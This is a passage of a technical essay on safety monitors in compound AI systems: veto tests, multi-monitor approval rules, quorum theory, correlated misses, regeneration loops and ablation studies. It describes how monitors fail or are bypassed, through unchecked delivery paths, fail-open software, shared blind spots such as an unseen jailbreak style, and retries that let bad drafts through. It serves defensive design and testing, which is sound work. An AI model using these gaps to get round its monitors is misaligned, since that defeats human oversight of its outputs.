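An engineer can test all three conditions together by making the monitor, C, refuse everything and checking whether any output still gets through. The test should run on a copy of the system, because blocking every output on the live product would cause an outage. The engineer first sends a set of harmless requests with C working normally, to confirm that the system delivers outputs for them. Then the engineer replaces C's verdict with a constant refusal and sends the same requests again through every entry point. The engineer checks for delivered outputs in the chat window, the outgoing mail and the database, since C's own log covers only outputs that reached C.

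A single delivery proves that C is not a veto and usually points to the gap. Finding no deliveries is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the paths that the requests took. If one request in 1,000 takes an unchecked path, 1,000 random requests have a 37% chance of missing it, and 3,000 still have a 5% chance. Picking requests from the graph, with at least one for each path, is more reliable. The caches should be full during the test, because clearing them first removes the stored replies that the test needs to find.

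Testing C by removing it, as one would test a generator, can give the opposite answer. If the software is fail-open, everything still gets through and C looks dispensable, because the removal test never tries a refusal. The two tests together separate four cases:

| | Nothing gets through when C refuses everything | Something gets through when C refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing gets through without C** | C has a veto, and the system is fail-closed | The system needs C to run, but C has no veto |
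| **Outputs get through without C** | C has a veto, and the system is fail-open | C has no veto, and the system can run without it |

The top right case can arise when C attaches a verdict to each output and a reviewer may release the ones C refuses. Without C, there are no verdicts and no output is released, but if C refuses every output, the reviewer can still release some.

### Approval rules for three monitors

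When several monitors judge the same output, the approval rule determines which monitors have a veto. If three monitors must all approve, each one has a veto. If two of the three approvals are enough, no single monitor can block the output, but any two can. If one approval is enough, all three must refuse to block it. When a system requires k approvals from n monitors, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block an output. In the weighted games of Aziz and colleagues, this corresponds to giving each monitor a weight of 1 and setting the quota to k. Every player has a veto when the quota equals the total weight, which here means that all monitors must approve.

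Each rule also has its own error rates. Suppose each monitor wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable outputs (false blocks) and wrongly approves 10% of harmful ones (misses), and that the monitors make their errors independently. Under "all must approve", an acceptable output survives only if none of the three refuses it, so the false-block rate is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A harmful output gets through only if all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. Under "two of three", a false block needs at least two wrong refusals:

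3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

A miss needs at least two wrong approvals:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Rule | Who can block | Power to prevent, per monitor | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | that monitor | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| All three must approve | any one | 1 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | any two | 1/2 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| One approval suffices | only all three | 1/7 | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

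The "two of three" rule lets through fewer harmful outputs and blocks fewer acceptable ones than a single monitor, without giving any monitor a veto. The "all must approve" rule lets through far fewer harmful outputs than "two of three" but blocks about 50 times as many acceptable ones.

Which of these two rules is better depends on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose a product generates a million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. "All must approve" lets one harmful output through and blocks about 58,700 acceptable ones, while "two of three" lets 28 through and blocks about 1,200. The stricter rule blocks roughly 2,100 more acceptable outputs for each additional harmful one it stops. If 100,000 of the million were harmful, that number would fall to about 19.

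A designer can also give only one monitor a veto. If an output needs approval from a specialist classifier and at least one of two general ones, only the specialist has a veto. In Aziz and colleagues' terms, the specialist has a weight of 2, the others have 1 each, and the quota is 3. With the same error rates, this rule wrongly blocks 2.04% of safe outputs and misses 1.9% of unsafe ones. The false-block rate is almost the same as for the specialist alone, so the veto should go to the monitor that wrongly blocks the fewest safe outputs.

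All of these figures assume independent errors. Eslamimehr (2026) proposes *SAGE*, a safety architecture in which every mandatory detector must pass an output, and proves that without this assumption, the probability that all the detectors miss is guaranteed only to be no higher than the lowest miss rate among them. For three monitors that each miss 10%, that guarantee is 10%, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

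### What quorum systems show about the trade-off

Distributed computing has a well-developed theory of the same trade-off. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) considers data copied across n servers, up to f of which may behave in any way, including returning false values. A client reads or writes by contacting a quorum, one of a fixed collection of server sets. For consistency, the paper requires any two quorums to share at least 2f + 1 servers, so that at least f + 1 of the shared servers are correct. A client then accepts a value only if f + 1 servers return it, which ensures that at least one correct server returned it. For availability, no possible set of faulty servers may be a blocking set, meaning a set that includes a member of every quorum.

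Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, because larger quorums overlap more but are easier to block. Malkhi and Reiter prove that both can be met only if n is greater than 4f. Tolerating one faulty server takes five servers, with quorums of four.

Malkhi, Reiter and Wool define a system's resilience in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* as one less than the size of its smallest blocking set, which they call a "transversal". Any system with a veto component has a resilience of zero, so a quorum system that must withstand even one faulty server cannot contain a veto component.

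Monitors have an easier job than these servers, since they give a verdict on one output and do not have to keep a stored value up to date. The n > 4f bound therefore does not apply to them, but the reasoning carries over. If a system requires k approvals from n monitors, a harmful output stays blocked as long as no more than k − 1 monitors wrongly approve it. An acceptable output gets through as long as no more than n − k wrongly refuse it. The two tolerances always add up to n − 1. With three monitors there are two errors to share out:

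- all must approve: two wrong approvals, no wrong refusals
- two of three: one of each
- one suffices: no wrong approvals, two wrong refusals

When every monitor has a veto, a harmful output gets through only if all of them miss it, but a single faulty monitor can block an acceptable output. A system needs at least 2f + 1 monitors to withstand f errors of either kind, so a two-of-three vote is the smallest rule under which one broken monitor can neither release a harmful output nor block an acceptable one.

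With a fourth monitor and the same error rates as before, "three of four" has 0.23% false blocks and 0.37% misses. It misses far fewer harmful outputs than "two of three", with a small rise in false blocks, but every output needs another check.

The same calculation covers monitors that crash. Suppose each of three monitors is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the system treats a missing response as a refusal. Requiring all three to approve then stops all outputs about 3% of the time, while requiring two of three stops them about 0.03% of the time. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool show that the probability of a shutdown is at least p^k, where p is each server's probability of crashing and k is the size of the smallest blocking set. With a veto, k is 1, so the system is down at least as often as the component that holds the veto.

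### Second opinions, new drafts and human reviewers

Many designs do something with a refused output other than discard it, and this can change who has a veto.

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every output and a more expensive one checks only those the first has flagged. An output is blocked only if both monitors flag it, so neither has a veto. With the error rates above, false blocks fall to 0.04%, but misses rise to 19% because a harmful output gets through if either monitor misses it. However much the monitors' errors overlap, this kind of cascade misses at least as many harmful outputs as the worse of the two monitors would alone. It saves money and reduces false blocks, but it does not catch more harm. If the second monitor instead checks the outputs the first has approved, either can block an output, so both have a veto, and the rates are 4% for false blocks and 1% for misses.

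With regeneration, the system answers a refusal by writing a new draft. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, study a version in which n checkers vote on each draft and the generator tries again until at least k approve. If b is the share of drafts that are bad, and p_b and p_g are the probabilities that a bad draft and a good draft win approval, then the share of bad answers among those delivered is

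b × p_b / (b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g).

Suppose a generator's drafts are bad 20% of the time, and a single monitor misses 10% of bad drafts and blocks 2% of good ones. If the system refuses whenever the monitor blocks a draft, 1,000 requests produce 784 good answers, 20 bad ones and 196 refusals. If it instead generates new drafts until one passes, they produce about 975 good answers and 25 bad ones. Every request gets an answer, but slightly more bad answers get through because each new draft gives the monitor another chance to miss. The increase is much larger for a request that can only lead to bad drafts. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that a bad draft gets through rises from 10% with one draft to 65% with up to ten.

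Watts and Sokol tested the method with six checkers and a threshold of four. In one task, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. The checkers reduced its rate of incorrect answers from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In the other task, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a passcode secret. It failed in 22% of unchecked responses but only 3.2% of checked ones, and only one of the 137 rejections was a mistake. The failure rate with checkers was higher than the 2.2% expected from a simple estimate, which assumed that every bad draft was equally likely to be approved. Some bad drafts are harder to recognize than others and survive repeated checking. The tests cover two narrow tasks with old models, and Watts and Sokol present them as a proof of concept.

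Under this rule, any three of the six checkers can refuse a draft. If the same three refuse every draft, the loop never ends and nothing gets through, so they remain a blocking set. A real product would limit retries, and the blocking sets would then depend on what happens at the limit. If the user receives a refusal, the blocking sets stay the same. If the software sends the last draft anyway, even all six checkers together can't block an output.

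Escalation moves the final decision to a person. If a reviewer can release what the monitor flags, the monitor has no veto. The reviewer has no veto either, because they never see the outputs that the monitor approves. The reviewer would have a veto if every output needed their approval, but this would take a very large staff. In the product with a million outputs a day, a single monitor would flag about 20,900, and reviewing only those at two minutes each would take 87 people working eight-hour shifts.

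Reviewers also sometimes fail to respond. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, describes one with three branches after the request for approval. Approval publishes the content, rejection sends it to a rejection-handling step, and a time-out passes the decision to a manager. The first reviewer can therefore block publication by rejecting the content, but not by failing to respond. SAGE has a stricter default. It sends uncertain cases to human review if someone has authorized such a review, and otherwise refuses them. The n8n study found that most of the workflows it examined connected the model's output to an action without any explicit human check.

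### For and against giving a monitor a veto

The main argument for a veto is that some harm cannot be undone. Eslamimehr argues that convenience for many users cannot justify even a rare response that makes a catastrophic attack materially easier. SAGE therefore rules out every response whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, and factors in the downsides of refusing only when choosing among the rest. A majority vote does not fit this reasoning well, because two monitors that miss a danger could outvote the one that detects it.

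A veto also simplifies auditing. If C meets all three conditions, an auditor worried about harmful outputs can concentrate on C and spend less time on the router and the generators. However, C can check every output and still miss some harmful ones. With a miss rate of 10%, one harmful output in ten gets through.

The most practical objection to vetoes is that false blocks accumulate. Teams tend to add a monitor for each new risk, and ten monitors that each have a veto and a 2% false-block rate will together block 18% of acceptable outputs if their errors are independent. *Kairos* argues that yes-or-no decisions make false blocks hard to avoid. Whether an action is authorized often depends on where information came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only estimate these, so it must err towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. Kairos reduces this problem by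 holding an action until the monitor can judge it, while the agent continues with changes that the system can still discard. The monitor must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will continue as if the action had happened. Holding an action preserves the veto and gives the monitor more information, but it helps only with actions that can wait.

A monitor with a veto can also take down the whole product. Running several copies protects against a crashed server, but not against a faulty update that makes every copy refuse. To recover from such an update, the operator needs a way to overrule the monitor, which breaks the third condition. No arrangement fully satisfies both needs, but requiring two named people to agree before overriding the monitor seems a reasonable compromise, since its veto still holds against every other component and any one person.

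Who controls the monitor also matters, because whoever writes its policy decides what no user can see. SAGE limits this power by letting its classifiers block a response but not report a user to an outside body, which requires separate authorization and a human decision.

These objections are strongest against a veto over everything a product does, which few products need. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, giving all three monitors a veto blocks about 2,100 more outputs for each additional harm it prevents. That is hard to defend for ordinary chat replies but easy for the deletion of a production database. Since the path condition applies to each kind of delivery separately, a designer can set a different rule for each. In a customer-service agent, C could have a veto over closing an account, while two of three classifiers decide whether the customer sees the confirmation.

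## How shared causes change the calculation

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both occur equals the product of their probabilities only if they are independent. Several of the results above therefore rely on independence. The 0.1% miss rate for three monitors that must all approve is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. The credit given to a backup also relies on it, because the delivery formula uses 0.1 × 0.1 as the chance that generators A and B are both down. Interpreting the Banzhaf index as a probability requires independence too, since the combinations of the other components are equally likely only if each one works half the time regardless of the others.

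Vetoes, minimal cut sets and the core involve no probabilities, so correlated failures do not affect them as long as the list of components is complete. Failure probabilities are much more sensitive to correlation. If A and B each fail 10% of the time, they could fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Assuming independence gives 1%, but how the components are connected does not justify that figure over any other in the range.

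### Generators that fail together

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for components that sometimes fail for a common reason. It splits each component's failure probability q into a shared part, βq, which takes down all the components at once, and a separate part, (1 − β)q. For two components,

probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

Suppose A and B each fail 10% of the time and half of those failures are shared. Both then fail 0.05 + 0.05² = 5.25% of the time, about five times as often as under independence. (The formula ignores the small overlap between shared and separate failures, which changes the answer by about 0.01 percentage points.)

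If the router R works 99% of the time and the output classifier C approves 97% of the time, the system delivers with probability 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.9475, or about 91.0%, compared with the earlier figure of 95.1%.

| Generators | Delivery if failures are independent | Delivery if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| A and B | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| A, B and a third | 95.9% | 91.2% |

B adds 8.6 percentage points to delivery when failures are independent but only 4.6 when half of them are shared, because B is more likely to be down when A fails. B is available for 90% of A's failures in the first case and 47.5% in the second. When half the failures are shared, a third generator adds almost nothing, and no number of generators could raise delivery above 91.2%.

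The model is crude for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause disables every member. It cannot represent an outage that hits only two of three generators. The value of β also cannot be worked out from the system's design, so it has to come from failure records or a guess.

### Adding the shared cause to the diagram

When the shared cause is known, an engineer can add it to the diagram as a component. Suppose A and B are two differently prompted versions of one base model, M, and an outage of M stops both. The delivery rule becomes

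R × C × M × max(A, B).

Switching off M alone gives 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so M is a veto missing from the original diagram. The minimal cut sets are now {R}, {C}, {M} and {A, B}. More generally, a shared cause is a veto whenever the components it disables include a blocking set. If A and C ran on M while B used another provider's model, M would still be a veto, because losing C alone stops everything in a fail-closed system.

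The Shapley–Shubik values change as well. With five components there are 120 orders of joining, and A gets the point only when R, C and M all come before it and B comes last. That happens in 6 orders, so A's value is 0.05, and B's is the same. R, C and M share the remaining 0.9 equally and get 0.3 each. C's value has fallen from 5/12, even though C can block exactly what it could before.

This diagram gives the same reliability as the beta-factor model. Suppose M works 95% of the time, and A and B each work 95% of the time while M is up. Delivery is then 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.9975, which again is about 91.0%. Multiplying is valid this time because A and B fail independently once M's state is fixed. Birnbaum's importance is about 0.96 for M, 0.94 for C, 0.92 for R and 0.05 for each generator, so M, which was missing from the earlier diagram, ranks first.

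To find such components, an engineer can list what each part needs to run (a base model, a provider, a cloud region, a login service) and add anything that appears more than once. This works for outages, but less well when a base model runs but gives wrong answers. If A and C both run on M, and M does not recognize a certain kind of text as harmful, A may write such text and C may approve it, which would still count as a success under the delivery rule.

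### Hard cases and separately built parts

Components can fail together even if they share no code, model or provider. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for a technique in which separate teams each write their own version of the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. They modeled the versions as random draws from the population of programs that developers might write. The share of that population that fails on an input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult the input is.

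On any single input, two randomly chosen versions fail independently, with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% that independence predicts.

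The effect can be far larger for safety monitors. Suppose 90% of harmful outputs are easy to recognize and each monitor misses 2% of them, while the remaining 10% are hard and each monitor misses 82%. Each monitor still misses 10% overall. If the monitors err independently within each group, the results for three of them are:

| Rule | Misses if all cases are equally hard | Misses with easy and hard cases |
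|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 9.3% |

Adding monitors to the majority vote makes it slightly worse. With five monitors and three approvals required, misses rise to 9.6%, and with very many monitors they approach 10%. Most monitors miss a hard case, so a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one example, where seven versions did better than any other number. In the limit of many versions, a majority vote fails only on inputs that at least half of the population get wrong: always when more than half do, and half the time when exactly half do. If no more than half get any given input wrong, voting is on average at least as reliable as using one version.

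Eckhardt and Lee's main example shows how misleading it can be to assume independence when failures are rare. They assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail and that no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, which gives an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Five versions would then bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but the difficulty model requires seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on real programs and chose these distributions for illustration, so seventeen is not an estimate for any actual system.

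The result is also an average over random choices of versions. Two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs, in which case they never fail together and do better than independence predicts. An operator who can test monitors before buying them can therefore look for such a pair. The common factor here is the input, so an engineer has no shared component to add to the diagram, but can instead calculate the miss rate separately for easy and hard cases and then average the results.

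### A floor on majority voting

A common-factor model gives difficulty a specific mathematical form, from which the limit of majority voting follows in a few lines. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula, which generates correlated errors from correlated variables with bell-shaped distributions. For each question, model j has a hidden score

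Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ.

All the models share U, which represents the question's difficulty, with lower values for harder questions. Each ξⱼ is specific to model j. U and the ξⱼ are independent standard normal variables, so any two scores have correlation ρ. Model j errs when its score falls below a threshold τ. If each model has error rate ε, then Φ(τ) = ε, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

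Once U has a fixed value u, the models err independently, each with probability

p(u) = Φ((τ − √ρ × u) / √(1 − ρ)).

With very many models, the share of wrong votes approaches p(u), and the majority is wrong if p(u) is above ½. Since Φ is above ½ only for positive arguments, this happens when u < τ/√ρ. The error of the majority therefore approaches

Φ(τ / √ρ).

If each model errs 10% of the time, τ is −1.28. With ρ = 0.5, τ/√ρ is −1.81, so the limit, Φ(−1.81), is about 3.5%. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best possible way of combining the votes has the same limit, assuming that true and false statements are equally common and that models err equally often on both. The best method can always ignore an extra vote, so its error never rises as models are added, and the error approaches 3.5% from above. A majority vote can't do better than the best method, so its error never falls below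 3.5% either.

Three models with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 have a majority error of about 6.6%. Three independent models with the same accuracy would have an error of 2.8%, which is lower than any number of the correlated models could reach. The error that remains however many models are added rises quickly with ρ, from 0.2% at ρ = 0.2 to 7.6% at ρ = 0.8. Turkmen and colleagues fitted an average ρ of 0.55 to twelve models answering medical questions, so 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

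ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and the correlation between the errors themselves is lower. At ρ = 0.5 and a 10% error rate, two models err together about 3.2% of the time, which makes the correlation between their errors about 0.25. Someone who measured 0.25 and put it into the formula as ρ would get a floor of 0.5%, seven times too low.

Correlation also changes which models are worth including. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, with independent errors, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. With correlated errors, a less accurate model may contribute more if it makes different mistakes. On the medical questions, their selection method added two OpenAI models first and then Qwen3-235b, which ranked only fifth for accuracy. Its best panel had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for picking by accuracy. The gain is modest,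 and better selection can lower the error floor only to the extent that less correlated models are available.

### The limit on stacking monitors

The 3.5% floor applies to majority votes, but a system can also require every monitor to approve. In the common-factor model with ρ = 0.5, if three monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, about 1.6% of harmful outputs would get past all three, sixteen times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. Adding monitors would keep lowering this rate, but slowly.

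This improvement stops if some condition can disable all the monitors at once. In his SAGE architecture, Eslamimehr considers an event, with a probability of at most γ, during which every detector may miss. An example would be a style of jailbreak that none of the detectors' training data covered. Outside the event, the detectors err independently, with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Adding the two cases gives

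joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

If γ is 5% and each detector has a 10% miss rate outside the event, the bound is 5.95% for two detectors, 5.1% for three and 5.0% for ten. Adding detectors shrinks only the product, so the bound never drops below γ.

This matters most to an operator who must show that a system meets a target. If the target is a joint miss rate of 1% and γ is 2%, the operator cannot prove that the system meets it by adding detectors or making each one more accurate. If γ is 0.5%, the product must be no more than about 0.5%, which requires at least three of these detectors. The real miss rate may be lower than the bound, since some detectors may still work during the event, but the operator would need evidence for that. Eslamimehr wants the record supporting a release to include estimates of γ and of the correlations between misses.

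Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai also checked seven techniques for making AI models safe against seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns training methods, so it does not give a value of γ for classifiers.

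Dung and Mai also argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if its failures overlap less with the rest. For example, suppose an operator has one monitor with a 10% miss rate and is choosing a second. In the beta-factor model, adding a monitor that also misses 10%, but shares half its misses with the first, gives a joint miss rate of 5.25%, while adding one that misses 30% independently of the first gives 3%.

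Correlated errors help under some rules. If one approval is enough to release an output, a harmful output gets through when any monitor misses it, so overlapping misses let fewer through. With three monitors, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the miss rate from 27.1% to about 21.8%. When all monitors must approve, false blocks are also rarer if the monitors wrongly refuse the same outputs.

### Power indices for dependent components

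Choosing between the two main power indices involves an assumption about how voters' decisions depend on one another. If each voter's probability of approving a proposal is drawn separately from the range 0 to 1, a voter's chance of being pivotal equals the absolute Banzhaf index. If all voters share one probability, drawn afresh for each proposal, that chance equals the Shapley–Shubik index. Straffin established this result in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* (1977), and Braham and Steffen restate it in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (2002).

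A's values on the two indices were 1/8 and 1/12. Because the components share a probability, they tend to be up or down together. If B is down, the probability that A is also down is 2/3, compared with 1/2 under independence.

Neither assumption suits a system in which only the generators have something in common. Straffin's "partial homogeneity" handles this case by dividing the voters into groups, each with its own shared probability. If A and B form one group and R and C are each in their own group, the index for R and for C falls from 3/8 to 1/3, because the generators are more often down together. A's index stays at 1/8, which is misleading because it counts A as pivotal whenever R and C work and B is down, even if A is also down. The probability that A is working while B is down, and so can replace it, falls from 1/4 to 1/6.

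Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, weight each combination by how plausible it is. They developed the method for parliaments, where some parties refuse to work together, and tested it on the German Bundestag and the French Assemblée Nationale. In the four-component example, an analyst could give half weight to combinations in which exactly one generator works. The weighted Banzhaf value is then 1/3 for R and C, as with partial homogeneity, but A's falls from 1/8 to 1/12. This version does show that A has become a less useful backup, because it weights each combination with A included. However, the analyst has to choose the weights, and a supplier whose revenue depended on the index would have an interest in that choice.

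Barlow and Proschan's measure is the probability that a given component's failure brings the system down. Iyer extended it to dependent lifetimes in 1992, and *On the Extensions of Barlow-Proschan Importance Index and System Signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) gives a formula that needs fewer assumptions. For each set of other components in which component i is pivotal, the formula adds the probability that exactly those components outlive i. A's importance is therefore the probability that R and C outlive it and B does not. If every order of failure is equally likely, this is 1/12, the Shapley–Shubik value, whether or not the lifetimes are independent. If R and C nearly always outlast both generators, the importance of A and of B each approach 1/2.

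The formula requires that no two components fail at exactly the same moment. An outage of the base model M that stops A and B together breaks this condition, so M has to be in the diagram as a component for the formula to apply.

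## Experiments that remove or replace components

The calculations so far start from a rule for when the system delivers an output. The owner of a large compound AI system may not have a reliable rule, but can use experiments instead. In an ablation, an engineer runs the complete system on tasks with known answers, then removes or bypasses one component and runs the same tasks again. If the success rate falls from 80% to 50%, the component contributed 30 percentage points.

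*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the measured effect of removing a component holds only for the configuration in which the engineer removed it. For example, when generators A and B back each other up, an engineer who removes one component at a time would rate both at zero. The paper also warns against changing the prompt, the tasks or the token budget at the same time, because those changes could also affect the result. This is hard to avoid because an agent's prompt has to describe every tool, so removing a tool also leaves the model more room for the task.

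A full factorial experiment runs every subset of the components. Let v(S) be the success rate when only the components in S are on. Component i's contribution to S is v(S with i) − v(S), and its Shapley value averages these contributions as before, except that v can now take any value between 0 and 1. With four components, the contributions to the empty set and to the set of all three others each have weight 1/4, and the other six each have weight 1/12.

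The experimenter also has to decide which of a component's roles to remove. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents compete for tasks, serve on a jury that judges proposals and add to a shared memory. The experiment removes an agent from all three roles at once. On coding tasks, a small model with 4 billion parameters gets a fairly high Shapley value even though it rarely wins a task, because its judgements and memories help the other agents. An experiment that removed it only from the competition would have missed this contribution.

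Removing a monitor shows how the system behaves without it, while the forced-block test described earlier shows what happens when it refuses. If every request in the task set is harmless, the output classifier C can affect the score only by wrongly blocking outputs, so its contribution will be zero or negative. The set therefore needs harmful requests too, with each harmful output that is delivered counted as a failure. Removal also does not show what happens when a component keeps running but gives wrong answers. Testing that requires replacing the component with a deliberately faulty one.

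### Swapping in better models

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, study agents built from four modules. Planning breaks the task into subtasks, reasoning works out the next step, action writes the command that carries it out, and reflection analyses what went wrong after a failure. Their method, ShapleyFlow, never switches a module off. It changes the language model that runs the module:

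1. Run all four modules on a baseline model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, and record the success rate.
2. Choose a target model. For every subset of modules, run that subset on the target model and the rest on the baseline. This gives 16 configurations, including the first.
3. Subtract the baseline's success rate from each result and calculate the four Shapley values.
4. Repeat for each target model, then assign to each module the model with the highest value for it.

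Yang and colleagues ran this experiment with nine target models on CapaBench, their benchmark of over 1,500 tasks in seven domains: shopping, navigation, ticket booking, mathematics, theorem proving, operating systems and robot coordination. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

The published results for one case include success rates for all 16 ways of assigning either the baseline model or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to four modules, tested on 250 algebra problems. The baseline solved 21.6% of the problems, and Claude in all four modules solved 84.4%. The table compares three ways of calculating how much each upgrade contributed, in percentage points.

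| Module | Gain from upgrading it alone | Loss from downgrading it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 37.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Planning | −3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Apart from rounding, only the Shapley values add up to the total gain of 62.8 points. Reflection adds nothing to an agent whose other modules are weak but 6.4 points to one whose other modules are strong. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because reflection has nothing to correct until action produces informative results and reasoning produces a coherent hypothesis. Upgrading planning alone lowered the success rate to 18.4%, although they describe it as an improvement. The drop is eight problems out of 250, which could easily be chance.

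Across the seven domains, the most valuable module depended on the task. Upgrading action to Claude 3.5 Sonnet contributed 44 points in mathematics and 66 in theorem proving, where a single badly formed step can make a correct idea fail. Reasoning mattered more for operating systems (46 points) and robot coordination (39 points). Reflection never contributed more than 7 points with any model. Larger models sometimes did worse. Moving all four modules from Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B cut the success rate in ticket booking from 19.9% to 1.6%, and the action module alone contributed −27.5 points.

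The mixes from step 4 beat every model used alone in four domains and tied with the best of them in two others. But in mathematics, the mix solved 83.8% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-32B alone solved 86.6%. A module's value is calculated from runs in which the other modules used either the same model or the baseline, so it does not measure how well models from different developers work together.

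ShapleyFlow measures how sensitive the system is to the quality of each module by swapping the model behind it. This is the right experiment for deciding where a better model is worth paying for, but it cannot identify single points of failure, because every module is present in all 16 configurations. Suppose a module only converts dates to a standard format, and the baseline model does this as well as any other. Upgrading it would change nothing, so its value would be zero, but deleting it might stop every ticket booking. Likewise, the action module's high value does not make it a veto, and the reflection module's low value does not prove that an agent could do without it.

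The choice of baseline also affects the results. In *Who's the MVP?*, an earlier version of the study, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline and checked whether pairs of target models kept the same order. The order held in 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection, the last not far above the 50% expected by chance.

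### When components interfere

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switches components off completely. The agent has five components, each a block of instructions in the prompt: planning (plan before each action), tool use (the commands for searching and for submitting an answer), memory (keep track of facts), structured reasoning (a format for each step) and reflection (evaluate progress). Liu ran all 32 subsets with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and answers are scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, is scored by the number of exact answers.

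| Component | Shapley value on HotpotQA | Shapley value on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use contributed far more than anything else on both benchmarks. Liu acknowledges that part of this contribution comes from the experiment's design, because switching off tool use also removes the command for submitting an answer. Planning made the agent worse on average. The 95% interval for its effect on HotpotQA runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so the harm is probably real but could be tiny.

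On GSM8K, the best set of components was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which reached an accuracy of 0.430. The full set scored 0.240, and removing planning from it raised the score to 0.420. The system is therefore not monotone, so the one-removal test for vetoes is unreliable. For example, the full set already misses an accuracy target of 0.35. If it still misses the target without memory, that result doesn't show whether memory is a veto component.

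To find veto components, the operator has to look at the sets that succeed. Three of the top-scoring sets that Liu lists reach 0.35: the best set, the same set with memory added (0.420), and tool use with memory and reflection (0.380). All three contain tool use and reflection, so on these figures both are veto components for reaching 0.35. If the target were lowered to 0.20, reflection would no longer be one, because tool use alone scored 0.220.

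A component can appear to help or hurt a system depending on which other components are present. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to a system with only tool use lowered F1 from 0.284 to 0.217. Removing it from the system with all the components also lowered F1, from 0.210 to 0.142.

Liu concludes that building an agent by adding one component at a time is unreliable, and claims that on GSM8K this search would stop at tool use alone. Liu's figures contradict that example, since adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 0.220 to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning gives the best set. Removing one component at a time did miss a better set on HotpotQA. From the full set, the best sequence of removals leads to tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, with an F1 of 0.271. The search stops there because removing any of the three lowers the score, although tool use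 alone reached 0.284.

*AEL* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that learns from its past episodes. Removing reflection lowered its score from 2.13 to 1.68, but every component the researchers added also lowered it, by 0.64 to 1.72. Over only 208 episodes, the agent lost more by exploring new strategies than it gained from them.

Interference seems to fade as models improve. The best small set beat the full set by 32% on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, by 19% with the 70-billion-parameter version, and by less than 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models than Haiku, now in wide use, may handle extra instructions even better. Liu tested only prompt text, so the results may not apply to separate programs such as a router or a database.

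### Removing an agent and leaving a substitute

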